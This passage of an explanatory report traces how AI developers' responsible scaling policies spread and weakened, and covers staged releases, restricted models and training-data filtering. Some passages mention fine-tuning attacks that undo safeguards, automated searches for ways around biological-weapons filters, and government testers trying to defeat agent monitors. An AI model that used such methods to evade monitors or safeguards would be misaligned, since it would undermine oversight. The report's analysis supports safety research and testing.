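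Every company described safeguards and oversight. Fewer set a threshold that would trigger action, and fewer still said when they would stop developing a model. These counts also overstate adoption, because a policy can include a feature without committing the company to much. For instance, xAI's policy outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Cohere's has no capability thresholds and deals with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, which are far less severe than the catastrophes METR had in mind.

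The policies' wording shows who copied whom. METR's second example in 2023 was "autonomous replication and adaptation", its own term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. By December 2025, only Magic, a small company that makes coding models, still listed this danger under METR's name. Later adopters seem to have borrowed more from other companies. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", and Microsoft sorts risks into low, medium, high and critical, as the first version of OpenAI's policy did. None of the others adopted Anthropic's safety levels. This pattern is roughly what theories of emulation predict.

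### Summits, deadlines and friends

Anthropic reports that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight, and both had other reasons to act. Before the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI announced a week before the summit that it was working on one. Google DeepMind published its policy just before the Seoul summit.

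Government pressure explains the later adoptions even better. Only two other companies published a policy in the eight months between Anthropic's and the Seoul summit. At Seoul, companies agreed to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The remaining nine published after Seoul, and five of them (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI) did so in the first ten days of that February. They would hardly have waited for the deadline if Anthropic's example had been enough.

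But governments had got the idea from elsewhere. In September 2023 METR could already point to a speech by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator, both discussing responsible scaling. METR seems to have supplied the content of the companies' policies, while governments gave them an occasion and a deadline. The companies also expected some kind of regulation, and having their own policies gave them a say in its form. It is hard to tell how much this motive mattered, since the summits and the bills came at the same time.

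METR also had ties to the AI companies. It credits much of the thinking behind its template to Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders. It also thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with the framing. Karnofsky co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, and later joined Anthropic, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. These connections probably helped METR get a hearing.

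Anthropic's own explanation is a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this works in recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. He writes that after hearing this from a few candidates, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is ahead. Amodei has an interest in believing this, and he doesn't name the companies or the practices. If he is right, though, part of what looks like influence by example is power in the market for researchers. METR could show that a policy was workable, but it couldn't put this kind of hiring pressure on OpenAI.

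### From promise to legal duty

Legislatures find it much easier to require something companies already do than something companies say is impossible. In California, for example, Senator Scott Wiener, whose press release METR had cited, wrote SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of academics for advice.

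*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with published information, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. It also recommended that policy draw on industry expertise and recognise leading safety practices. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It kept the requirement to publish a protocol but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk.

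New York and Illinois followed. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the states' requirements.

| Instrument | In effect | What it asks of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
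| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the above, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | August 2025 | Keep a framework with measurable levels of risk, and send each update to the AI Office |

The voluntary policies influenced each of these. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that the New York and Illinois bills would both require annual outside audits. Only the Illinois bill became law with that requirement, which was the part companies were not yet doing.

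The EU code, though voluntary, keeps more of METR's structure than the American laws do. Signatories must define at least one risk level that their model has not yet reached, so they have to plan ahead. They also agree to keep developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny, but this commitment is the closest thing in force to a legal version of the promise to stop.

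The practice is still voluntary in Washington. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. None of these four layers covers when a company should stop. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

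### The tugs without radios

Courts can also turn a voluntary practice into a duty without a new statute. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs in the area had heard the forecast and taken shelter. Most of the trade didn't supply radios, but in 1932 the federal appeals court in New York held the tugs unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts, rather than the industry, must decide what prudence requires.

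In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), written for the research organisation RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey warned that AI developers who neglect industry-leading safety practices may greatly increase their liability under American negligence law. One company's demonstration of a safeguard could therefore increase its rivals' legal risk. One company might show, for example, that a filter for weapons questions works and is affordable. If a rival without a filter is later sued over an attack that its model assisted, it can't simply answer that hardly anyone used one. Anthropic has written that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and a claimant's lawyer could quote that against another developer.

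The argument has limits. Hand relied on a good radio being cheap and reliable, and a court may not think the same of security measures that would slow a company's research for years. It would be harder still to argue that a prudent company should have stopped developing models while its competitors carried on. The claimant also has to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when a criminal used the model to cause it. And a court can act only after somebody has suffered the harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic.

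### Anthropic drops the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. It had previously called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version removed that language. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. It moved some former commitments into the second group, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights.

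In its unusually candid published explanation, Anthropic lists what its example achieved: its own stronger safeguards, similar policies at other companies, and laws in California, New York and Europe. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. That mostly failed because it was hard to tell whether a model had reached one. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low. But even a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

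Anthropic's two further reasons are that the American government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models on its own. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

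The old promise always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened it to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its own policy in April 2025.

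Anthropic never used the clause. Under METR's template, using it would have meant announcing that the company's work was no longer safe, whereas the company could rewrite its policy without saying so. Anthropic maintains that its models had not yet created that situation.

### Was it right to?

Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on that promise when making important decisions. Some took jobs or gave their support because they believed Anthropic had bound itself. The critics say that if a company can rewrite a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient, it was only ever a statement of current intentions, and Anthropic should have described it that way.

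An earlier warning came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model that needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic calls the change a minor revision on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, add that the promise had been useful even if Anthropic would probably never have paused. Breaking it openly would have brought public scrutiny, whereas a report that admits to a high risk and then justifies a release probably won't. A pause would have been an expensive and therefore credible sign that the company believed its own warnings. They also fear that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse. If the problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic ought to be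 pushing harder for regulation than it is.

The best argument for Anthropic's position is that pausing alone might make the world less safe. Less careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and much of its ability to do safety research. Its defenders also think the old policy was distorting its judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so everyone involved had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. Without the threat of a forced stop, a company may be more honest about the dangers it finds.

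Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place and added some useful commitments. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models if they pose significant extra risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reached one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress, but outsiders can at least see when it misses one.

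Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. That seems right as a judgement of Anthropic, but the change is bad for the norm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December, includes commitments to follow its industry-wide recommendations where Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. In the terms of the threshold model, Anthropic has changed from a company that would act first to one that waits for the others, and if they all have the same policy, none of them will act first.

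### Changes that nobody announced

Anthropic's rewrite attracted attention because Anthropic explained it. Most changes to these policies attract much less attention. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find from the twelve companies, 43 in all, and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the action or how strong the obligation was. For each material change, he then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

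For eight of the pairs, the company had published an account that he could check. They contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which commitment or group of commitments changed, and how | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something of the kind had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no account of any of them.

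Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less prominent document. In their accounts of the changes, companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x", over 2020 to 2024 rates. The new version refers only to vaguer "historical rates", though the company described the capability levels as sharper in its announcement.

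The 75% figure overstates how much the policies have weakened, because it excludes 173 entirely new commitments that Zhu also found. With them included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. A count can't show whether the policies got better or worse overall, because a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop. But the changes do fit the general pattern, in which companies add procedures and loosen constraints.

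Anthropic's third version is the clearest example. It weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Anthropic is the only company that publishes marked-up copies showing every edit. It has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one. It explained its reasons for the main changes at length but did not mention 27 of the 86.

Claude models, made by one of the companies being graded, did much of the study's coding. Zhu was the only human coder. When other Claude models repeated part of the work, they agreed closely on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes, but much less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The 30% is therefore more reliable than the combined 64%. Zhu also cautions that silence about a change doesn't prove an intention to hide it, since the people who write a summary may just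 describe the changes they care about.

California's law could in theory have made matters worse, because a company that must comply with its published framework has a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, which may mean the law doesn't cover its voluntary promises. So far there is little sign that the law has led companies to weaken their commitments. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 72% in the five completed afterwards, though eight pairs are too few to show much either way. The law requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU code calls for a changelog. Zhu proposes that companies should also have to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. This would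 take an afternoon's work and let outsiders hold companies to their promises without comparing two long documents.

### A threshold without a stop

The new policy was soon tested. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which is defined as a doubling of the rate of progress. Doubling the rate more than doubles a year's improvement. If models would ordinarily improve ninefold in a year by Anthropic's measure of effective scale, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that Anthropic had judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, that this model did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain".

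Under the 2025 version of the policy, a dramatic acceleration of this kind would have required Anthropic to provide much stronger security, or to pause if it couldn't, unless it used the escape clause. The current policy requires Anthropic to pursue its roadmap goals, which include better security research and comprehensive records of its AI development, and to publish Risk Reports with outside review. For the industry, Anthropic recommends far more demanding measures at the same threshold, namely protection against theft by leading states and controls that even the chief executive couldn't get around.

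Anthropic then voluntarily slowed down a little. On 30 November Amodei announced that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company would not use it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, so investors don't seem to have thought the wait would hurt the company.

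Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, was scathing about Amodei's 14-day waits in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself in earnest, so the waits would add up to twelve weeks. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) that the period could grow. Amodei still regards a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

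Publishing a safety policy has therefore become a norm, and for large developers increasingly a legal requirement, through the combined efforts of a nonprofit that wrote a template, a willing company, two summits and several legislatures. The willingness to halt development unilaterally spread only in written policies. Eight companies once wrote down conditions for halting, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that four of the most important had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. One company has come closest to keeping the promise, by waiting two weeks, but it had already removed the promise from its policy.

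## Can a small lab lead by example?

A safety policy mostly governs what a developer will do later. A lab can also change what it does now, accept the drawbacks, and hope that larger companies copy it. Labs have held models back, published what rivals keep secret, and tested unproven safeguards. Large developers have followed some of these examples, but usually when the lab that set them could also take their users.

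### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It released a version less than a tenth that size and withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the decision as an experiment. The company wasn't sure the decision was right, but it thought AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish, and it wanted to start that discussion. In May it adopted staged release, which gave people time to study each version before the next one came out.

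| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and a model card |

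OpenAI lost little by waiting, since it had nothing to sell, and it learned something from the delay. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

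A few labs followed OpenAI in withholding large text generators. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of Grover, a similar generator. AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own generator, which it described as equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. OpenAI wanted to show that coordination was possible, so its account may be biased, but AI21's choice of size is specific enough to be good evidence of copying.

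Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had less reason to cooperate. He had built his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, and in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he promised to release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to OpenAI, he kept it private. He still doubted that GPT-2 was very dangerous, but he had come to think that a habit of caution was worth establishing before somebody built a model that was. This is an unusually clear case of persuasion, because OpenAI had no power over him.

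A single other team was enough to defeat the purpose of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to copy. The two students had copied this one with no experience of language modelling. They needed about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google supplied, and they adapted the code for Grover, a language model whose makers had followed OpenAI's example. They also rebuilt GPT-2's unpublished dataset. By early 2023 their version was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

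Larger companies had not adopted staged release. In October 2019, Google released T5, a language model with up to 11 billion parameters, so OpenAI's full GPT-2 was not the largest model available when it came out in November. OpenAI still kept to its release schedule, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

Few labs followed the example OpenAI set when it released GPT-2 in stages. From 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept the weights on its own servers. This let the company cut off abusive users, but also let it charge everyone else, so the decision is weak evidence of a norm of withholding models for safety. Connor Leahy helped found EleutherAI that year, and the group set out to build a version of GPT-3 that anyone could download. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry instead settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and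 then releasing it to everyone.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview revive the norm?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the public. No major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Three of the seven people who signed the original GPT-2 announcement (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark) later helped to found Anthropic. They may well have had GPT-2 in mind when they withheld Mythos, but if so, the idea survived because they took it to a new company, not because the industry had kept it as a norm.

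Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, its previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic said it restricted the model mainly because of these hacking skills, and that its safety policy had not required it to. It gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists up to $100 million in usage credits for them, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

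Anthropic also had a practical reason to wait. Before the announcement, it had accidentally made public a draft blog post about Mythos. According to The Information, Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was "very expensive" to run and would have to become much more efficient before a general release. The company's servers were already struggling to keep up with demand. It might not have been able to serve many more customers, so it may have given up fewer sales than the restriction suggests.

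Sceptics saw the announcement as a publicity exercise. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, called it "a PR success, if nothing else", and said many of his colleagues thought the model was roughly what they had expected. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, compared it to GPT-2 and accused Anthropic of playing the media. But good publicity doesn't show that the fear was insincere. British government testers, who had early access, found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete those tasks before April 2025.

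The restriction lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and gave its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to vetted partners. Fable 5 passes most of the risky requests it gets about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Nolan reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) that Anthropic attributed the timing to greater confidence in its safeguards, and that it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 cost 60% less per token than Mythos Preview. The lower price fits the explanation in the leaked draft, although price doesn't directly measure what a model costs to run.

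OpenAI restricted models too, but it probably didn't get the idea from Anthropic. On the day of the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies, to be released through a vetting programme it had opened earlier in the year. A week later OpenAI offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, and said it would expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. In May OpenAI also offered vetted users a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, which Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*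 (2026) put roughly on par with Mythos.

In September OpenAI limited the strongest hacking features of its Astra model to a small group of testers. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. After the recent Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had also stopped training new models for two weeks and delayed Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, adds that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as critical revenue. These circumstances would have given OpenAI reason to vet users even if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

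Both companies now sell a guarded model to the public and give vetted users a freer one. This is closer to what OpenAI described in April than to Anthropic's original refusal. Mythos briefly revived the purpose of staged release, which was to give others time to prepare, and defenders used that time to look for flaws in their software. But Anthropic was no longer a small actor by then, and two companies that reach the same capability within weeks of each other and face the same danger don't need an example to make them cautious.

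### DeepSeek and OpenAI's open weights

The best-known example of opening up came from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab set up by a hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model on general sale. Anyone could download R1's weights, change them and sell the result, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained the model. It had previously estimated that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

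DeepSeek gave R1 away, which let other companies sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek. The release also made the little-known lab famous very quickly, and that was probably worth more to it than the lost fees.

OpenAI's leaders reacted quickly. On 31 January, Sam Altman wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy wasn't the top priority. Two months later he announced that an open-weight model was coming. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. That month Altman told CNBC that without such a release, the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models. He said this had weighed heavily in the decision, though it wasn't the only factor.

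Competition explains most of this. Meta had already shown OpenAI that a company could release good weights and prosper when it released Llama 2 in July 2023, but OpenAI didn't follow. Unlike Llama 2, R1 was close to OpenAI's best model and came from a country whose technology Washington regarded as a threat. OpenAI's choice of what to open also fits this explanation. The larger gpt-oss model performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper products, and two days after releasing it, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with closed weights. That makes more sense if OpenAI wanted programmers to build on its free model instead of a Chinese one than if it had come to believe in openness.

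A smaller change owes more to demonstration. OpenAI had shown users only a brief summary of o1's reasoning, partly so that rivals couldn't train on it, whereas R1 displayed all of its reasoning. In the same Reddit session, Altman promised a more detailed display and wrote "credit to R1 for updating us". Few small actors get such explicit credit from a rival. OpenAI had learned from R1 that users liked to read a model's reasoning, and it expanded the summaries on 6 February, 17 days after R1's release, though it still didn't show the full text.

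### Openness that the leaders have not copied

DeepSeek didn't publish the training data for R1, and OpenAI didn't publish it for gpt-oss. Two noncommercial groups have gone much further. AI2, a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, released its first OLMo model in February 2024 with the weights, training data, code and copies of the model from different points in its training. A later tool, OLMoTrace, searches the training data for passages that match the model's output, so a user who doubts an answer can see whether the model is repeating something and where that text came from.

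In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They published the code for rebuilding its dataset. They also removed pages from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the owners objected. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview that its crawler follows standard practice on such requests, which leaves open what happens to pages the company already holds.

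These projects aren't toys. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a model at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or part of one. The larger Apertus model learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or nearly two thirds of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. The Swiss public paid for much of this through the supercomputing centre. AI2 has a rich founder's money behind it and in 2025 won $152 million in support from the American government and Nvidia.

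None of the leading developers has copied OLMo's and Apertus's openness about data. The simplest reason is that the two projects showed a developer can list its sources, which nobody doubted. OpenAI never claimed that it couldn't, and the copyright lawsuits give it a reason not to. A more useful demonstration would be a model that matched the leaders using only text whose owners had agreed, because it is uncertain how much worse a model gets when its developer respects everyone's wishes. Apertus is a step towards that, but it performed well below the best closed models of its time, so a frontier developer could reasonably conclude that respecting those wishes still makes a model much worse.

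The comparison with DeepSeek is imperfect, because publishing training data carries more legal risk than publishing weights. But AI2 had been releasing both for almost a year before R1 appeared, and OpenAI showed no sign of feeling pressure to respond.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A small lab can also test whether a safeguard works and what it costs. In the earlier example, a company adopts a safeguard after a small lab shows that it is cheap. EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators ran this kind of test on data filtering, which removes dangerous material from a model's training data. Most safeguards teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the answers, and anyone who can download the weights can undo them with a little more training. If filtering keeps the model from learning the answers in the first place, there should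 be less to recover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some learned from ordinary text. For others, the researchers first removed material that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their filter worked in two steps:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, and passed any document without them.
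2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, but about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after their original training.

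A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. A multiple-choice test is also a poor substitute for laboratory work, and the models were too small to be much help to a terrorist. By the same rule of thumb, training one took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold. A much larger model might use the ordinary biology left in the data to work out what the filter removed.

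Filtering also wouldn't have solved Anthropic's problem with Mythos. Anthropic describes the model's hacking ability as a direct result of its general skill with software. A chatbot can still be good without training on papers about dangerous viruses, but programmers wouldn't buy a model that hadn't learned to program.

Frontier developers do filter hazardous data, but OpenAI started before *Deep Ignorance*. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o said it had filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reused those filters for gpt-oss, as it said in a model card published three days before *Deep Ignorance*. On 19 August 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which filtering cut a model's score on questions about such weapons by 33%, measured relative to guessing, with little harm to its other abilities. Anthropic had trained several models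 for this, so it must have begun before it could read the British and EleutherAI results.

*Deep Ignorance* therefore can't have given the leading companies the idea. But it gave everyone else evidence they could check, because the researchers released their models and anyone could attack them. The companies give outsiders far less evidence. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" without saying whether they remove information about weapons. Developers that release weights probably have the most to learn from the experiment, since they can't screen a user's requests once the model is on the user's own computer.

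### Does anyone listen to a lab that doesn't compete?

Much of this evidence fits the view that large developers notice a lab only when it competes with them, and that its influence by then is market power. The labs that copied OpenAI's caution in 2019 were small themselves, and Google ignored it. OpenAI reversed its position on open weights in response to a competitor, after ignoring Meta's example for two years and AI2's for one.

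A lab near the frontier may influence its rivals through market power, by taking their customers, but they may also learn from its results. A result from a model much like their own is better evidence than a result from a small one. DeepSeek influenced OpenAI in both ways within a few weeks. OpenAI released open weights mainly to stop programmers from building on Chinese models, but it changed how it displayed reasoning because it had learned something about users from R1, for which Altman credited DeepSeek.

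To teach a frontier developer something, a lab therefore needs a model of comparable size more than it needs customers. Money can buy that scale without buying market power. The Swiss universities that trained Apertus used about 280 times as much computing as one of the *Deep Ignorance* models took, and they are no threat to OpenAI's sales. If a public lab trained a filtered model on that scale and it stayed useful and ignorant of weapons, developers would have much less reason to dismiss the result as something that only works in small models. If one of them then adopted the method and said where it came from, market power could not explain the adoption. Nobody seems to have tried this yet, and the experiment gets more expensive every year that the leading models keep growing.

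## Can middle powers influence developers they do not host?

A middle power can pay for experiments that most small labs can't afford, as Switzerland did with Apertus, and it can invite heads of government to a summit. It may also be able to pressure developers, which is a different kind of influence.

| Tool | What the state does | What a developer loses by refusing to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Withholds equipment, memory or materials | Computing power |
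| Data centres | Attaches conditions to sites or electricity | Room to expand |
| Market access | Bars a product, as Italy did in 2023 | Customers |
| Testing | Looks for flaws and reports them | A free check on its safeguards |
| Convening | Brings companies and governments together | Goodwill, and a say in what they agree |
| Model policies | Publishes a framework for others to copy | Very little |

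Chip supply, data centres and market access give a state leverage, while testing, convening and model policies are forms of demonstration.

Few middle powers have much leverage, and those that do find it awkward to use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that American companies depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for machines, memory and materials used to make AI chips. But it advises against using that dependence to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation with Washington. Britain has less to withhold. According to Cavanaugh and Singer's *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026), some British data centre projects face waits of fifteen years, and industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in America.

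Frontier developers have given British government testers access that they give hardly any other foreign body. This makes Britain the best available test of what a state can do by demonstration. The test is imperfect because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American, and because Parliament could still regulate all of these companies.

### The UK AI Security Institute

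AISI, which also built the testing tool Inspect, was formed in 2023 out of a government taskforce that had £100 million in initial funding. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, or about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every three days.

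By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called its testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of former OpenAI and Google employees. Those ties probably help AISI get developers to listen, as METR's do, and they make it just as hard to tell where an idea began.

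AISI tests models by agreement with the companies. It has announced partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It can do things a customer can't, such as switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. It has also tried to defeat the systems some developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer.

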